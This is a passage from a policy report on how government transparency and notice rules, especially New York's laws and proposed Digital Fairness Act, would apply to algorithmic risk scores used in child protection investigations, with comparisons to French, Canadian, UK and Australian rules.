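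Neither memorandum binds a county or a state, so neither has given families in Pittsburgh or Brooklyn a right to notice. But the federal Administration for Children and Families, which is paying for ten pilots of predictive models, could make notice to families a condition of such grants.

### New York State: two laws cut back within weeks

New York has come closest to a state law on the subject but has twice retreated. In December 2024 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the LOADinG Act, which required state agencies to keep meaningful human review of certain automated decisions and to assess their impact. Amendments she signed on 14 February 2025 removed both requirements, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. The remaining provisions mostly require a list of software used in employment decisions and a state inventory of AI systems that affect the public. The inventory covers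 state agencies' systems that influence child welfare decisions, but not New York City's model, which belongs to a city agency.

A second law followed in December 2025. It would have required government agencies to disclose any tool that supports or replaces human decisions, assess it every two years, and stop using it if the assessment found discrimination, according to BillTrack50's *NY S07599* (2025). The law defined agencies to include local bodies, so it would probably have covered the county departments that run child protection outside New York City.

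Eight weeks later, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8831* (2026) repealed the disclosure and assessment rules before they took effect. Counties and cities now have to list only the software they use for employment decisions, and only "to the extent feasible", so the list need not include software that scores families.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The most complete American proposal is New York's Digital Fairness Act (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill S4276*, 2025). It has been in a Senate committee since February 2025, and earlier versions date to 2021. If the legislature does not pass it before the session ends this month, a sponsor will have to introduce it again.

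The bill defines an automated decision system as anything "designed to aid or replace human decision making", and expressly includes scores and predictions. It covers the state, counties and cities, whenever a system contributes to deciding someone's "rights, benefits, opportunities, or services". An agency would have to tell the people affected that the system is in use and give its name, version and supplier. It would also have to explain the particular decision, including:

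- how much a person was involved;
- how the system reached the decision, and which variables it considered;
- the justification for the decision;
- whether, and how, the agency departed from the system's recommendation;
- how to contest the decision and ask for human review.

The New York bill is unusual in requiring both an explanation and a justification. In the seven-year-old's case, the agency would have to explain what part the score played and why weeks of hunger could amount to neglect. This justification would make it easier for her to dispute the agency's reasoning than under the French code. But the bill does not require the agency to disclose the weights used in her case, as the French code does, so she would find it harder to spot a wrong record.

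The bill would also require an agency that changed its model to keep a copy of the old one so that people could challenge past decisions. This would help a family in a county that, like Allegheny, has used several versions. The bill would bar payment for a system if the contract's confidentiality terms interfered with these duties. A New York county could not sign an agreement like Colorado's, which keeps the model's final list of facts confidential, if it prevented the county from explaining its decisions.

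If human review did not overturn the decision, the person could sue. A successful plaintiff would receive at least $10,000 for each violation, plus legal costs.

For a family under investigation, the main gap is in the right to review. Only someone who "was denied or assigned a right, benefit, opportunity or service" may ask for a review, and an agency would say that an investigation is none of these. A parent could reply that the investigation affects her rights, but the wording does not clearly support her.

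The bill's notice rules contain no exception for an open investigation or a dangerous parent, and they set no date for the notice. An agency might have to write to every adult whose records contributed to the score and whom the decision affects. A violent former partner could learn from the letter that somebody had reported the household. The bill lets a state committee write more detailed notice rules, and the most useful one for child protection would be a delay until the investigation closes.

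### Testing the rules against a hotline score

The table compares how each rule would treat a score like Allegheny County's if the rule applied to child protection agencies.

| Rule | A score that only assists | A decision to investigate | What the parent would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| French code | Covered | Doubtful, since a court may see it as preparatory | Notice and, on request, the weights in her case |
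| Canadian Directive | Covered | Probably covered for notice, doubtful for an explanation | A general notice, and perhaps an explanation |
| UK transparency records | Covered if its influence is significant | Covered | Nothing addressed to her |
| UK data law since 2026 | Not covered if a person is meaningfully involved | Covered only if it affects her significantly | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest |
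| US federal memorandum of 2025 | Covered only if it is a principal basis for the decision | Covered only if the effect is significant | Human review, where appropriate |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Covered | Unclear | Notice, variables, justification and how to contest |
| New York City's inventory law | Covered | Covered | Nothing addressed to her |

The rules that most clearly cover an investigation do not entitle the parent to an individual notice or explanation. It is easy for an agency to publish a record about a tool because the record does not describe a particular family, so the agency need not worry about warning an abusive parent or exposing a relative's records.

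No rule in the table excuses an agency because the caseworker cannot see the score. But the duties in France and in the New York bill apply to the decision that the score influenced. In Allegheny County, that is the decision to screen in the report. The notice should come with that decision, but the family normally gets no letter and learns of it when a caseworker knocks on the door. The decision that matters most to the parent comes later, if the agency asks a court to remove the child. The people who recommend removal have not seen the score, so the court papers would not need to mention it.

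A letter to the family after the investigation closes would solve this, because it would count as notice of the earlier decision.

### New York City's missing office

New York City has passed a law that could give parents somewhere to complain. The City Council voted 48 to 0 on 25 November 2025 to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). The office is supposed to assess the risks of city agencies' tools before they go into use, receive complaints from the public and take corrective action. ACS, the city's child protection agency, sees "no basis for a complaint" about its model, but it would no longer be the only agency to decide that.

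The law required the office to open by June 2026. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported no sign of it in July, although the city's budget included $1.4 million for six employees.

The delay continues a pattern described in City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025). A city task force on automated decisions, launched in 2018, took almost a year to hold its first public meeting. The task force led the city to appoint an algorithms officer, but the next mayor abolished the post in 2022. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, warned the council that the new legislation did not specify standards for using the tools or criteria for auditing them.

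Six people would have to cover 86 tools, including the six that ACS runs. They could not examine many families' scores one by one, but they could look into a complaint about a problem that affects a large group, such as parents who get higher scores from the model because they once used mental health services.

### What a public register can do for one parent

New York City's inventory grew from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022 to 86 at 19 agencies in 2025, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). The rise probably reflects both more software and better reporting, but nobody can tell how much each contributed while agencies decide for themselves what to report.

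*UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that, by the end of 2025, UK departments had published records for all the tools they had identified as within scope in March 2025. The total has since reached 125. The departments complied well, but the target was narrow. It excluded the public bodies attached to them and relied on departments to identify their own tools, as New York's does.

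Since February 2025, Australia has required federal bodies to publish statements about their use of AI. But researchers led by the University of Sydney found that many of the statements were hard to find or told readers little, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

Even a poor entry can help a parent's lawyer. ACS has told a journalist that it had no records matching their request, but a lawyer who can cite the ASAP Tool by the agency's own name for it, with its starting date and purpose, is harder to turn away. The lawyer can also quote the entry to a judge who doubts that the agency scores families.

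A mother can learn from the entry what the model predicts, which can correct a serious misunderstanding. New York City's model predicts substantiated abuse, so a mother under investigation for neglect would learn that a flag was not a finding about her child's meals.

But she can't learn from the register whether the agency scored her family, whether the score was high, or whether another woman's jail booking contributed to it. It also gives her no deadline, no hearing and nobody to ask. She has to find the register herself, probably in the same weeks that a caseworker is visiting her home.

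Agencies could make entries more useful by listing the facts the model uses, the dates of each version, and how often staff override the result. The override rate matters because several of these rules depend on how much staff rely on the score. An entry should also name a person who answers families' questions.

A pending New York City bill, *NYC Council Introduction 466* (intro.nyc, 2026), would require ACS, when an investigation begins, to give parents a form in several languages that explains their rights. The council could also require the form to state that ACS uses a model to choose some investigations for extra review, and to give the tool's name and a contact.
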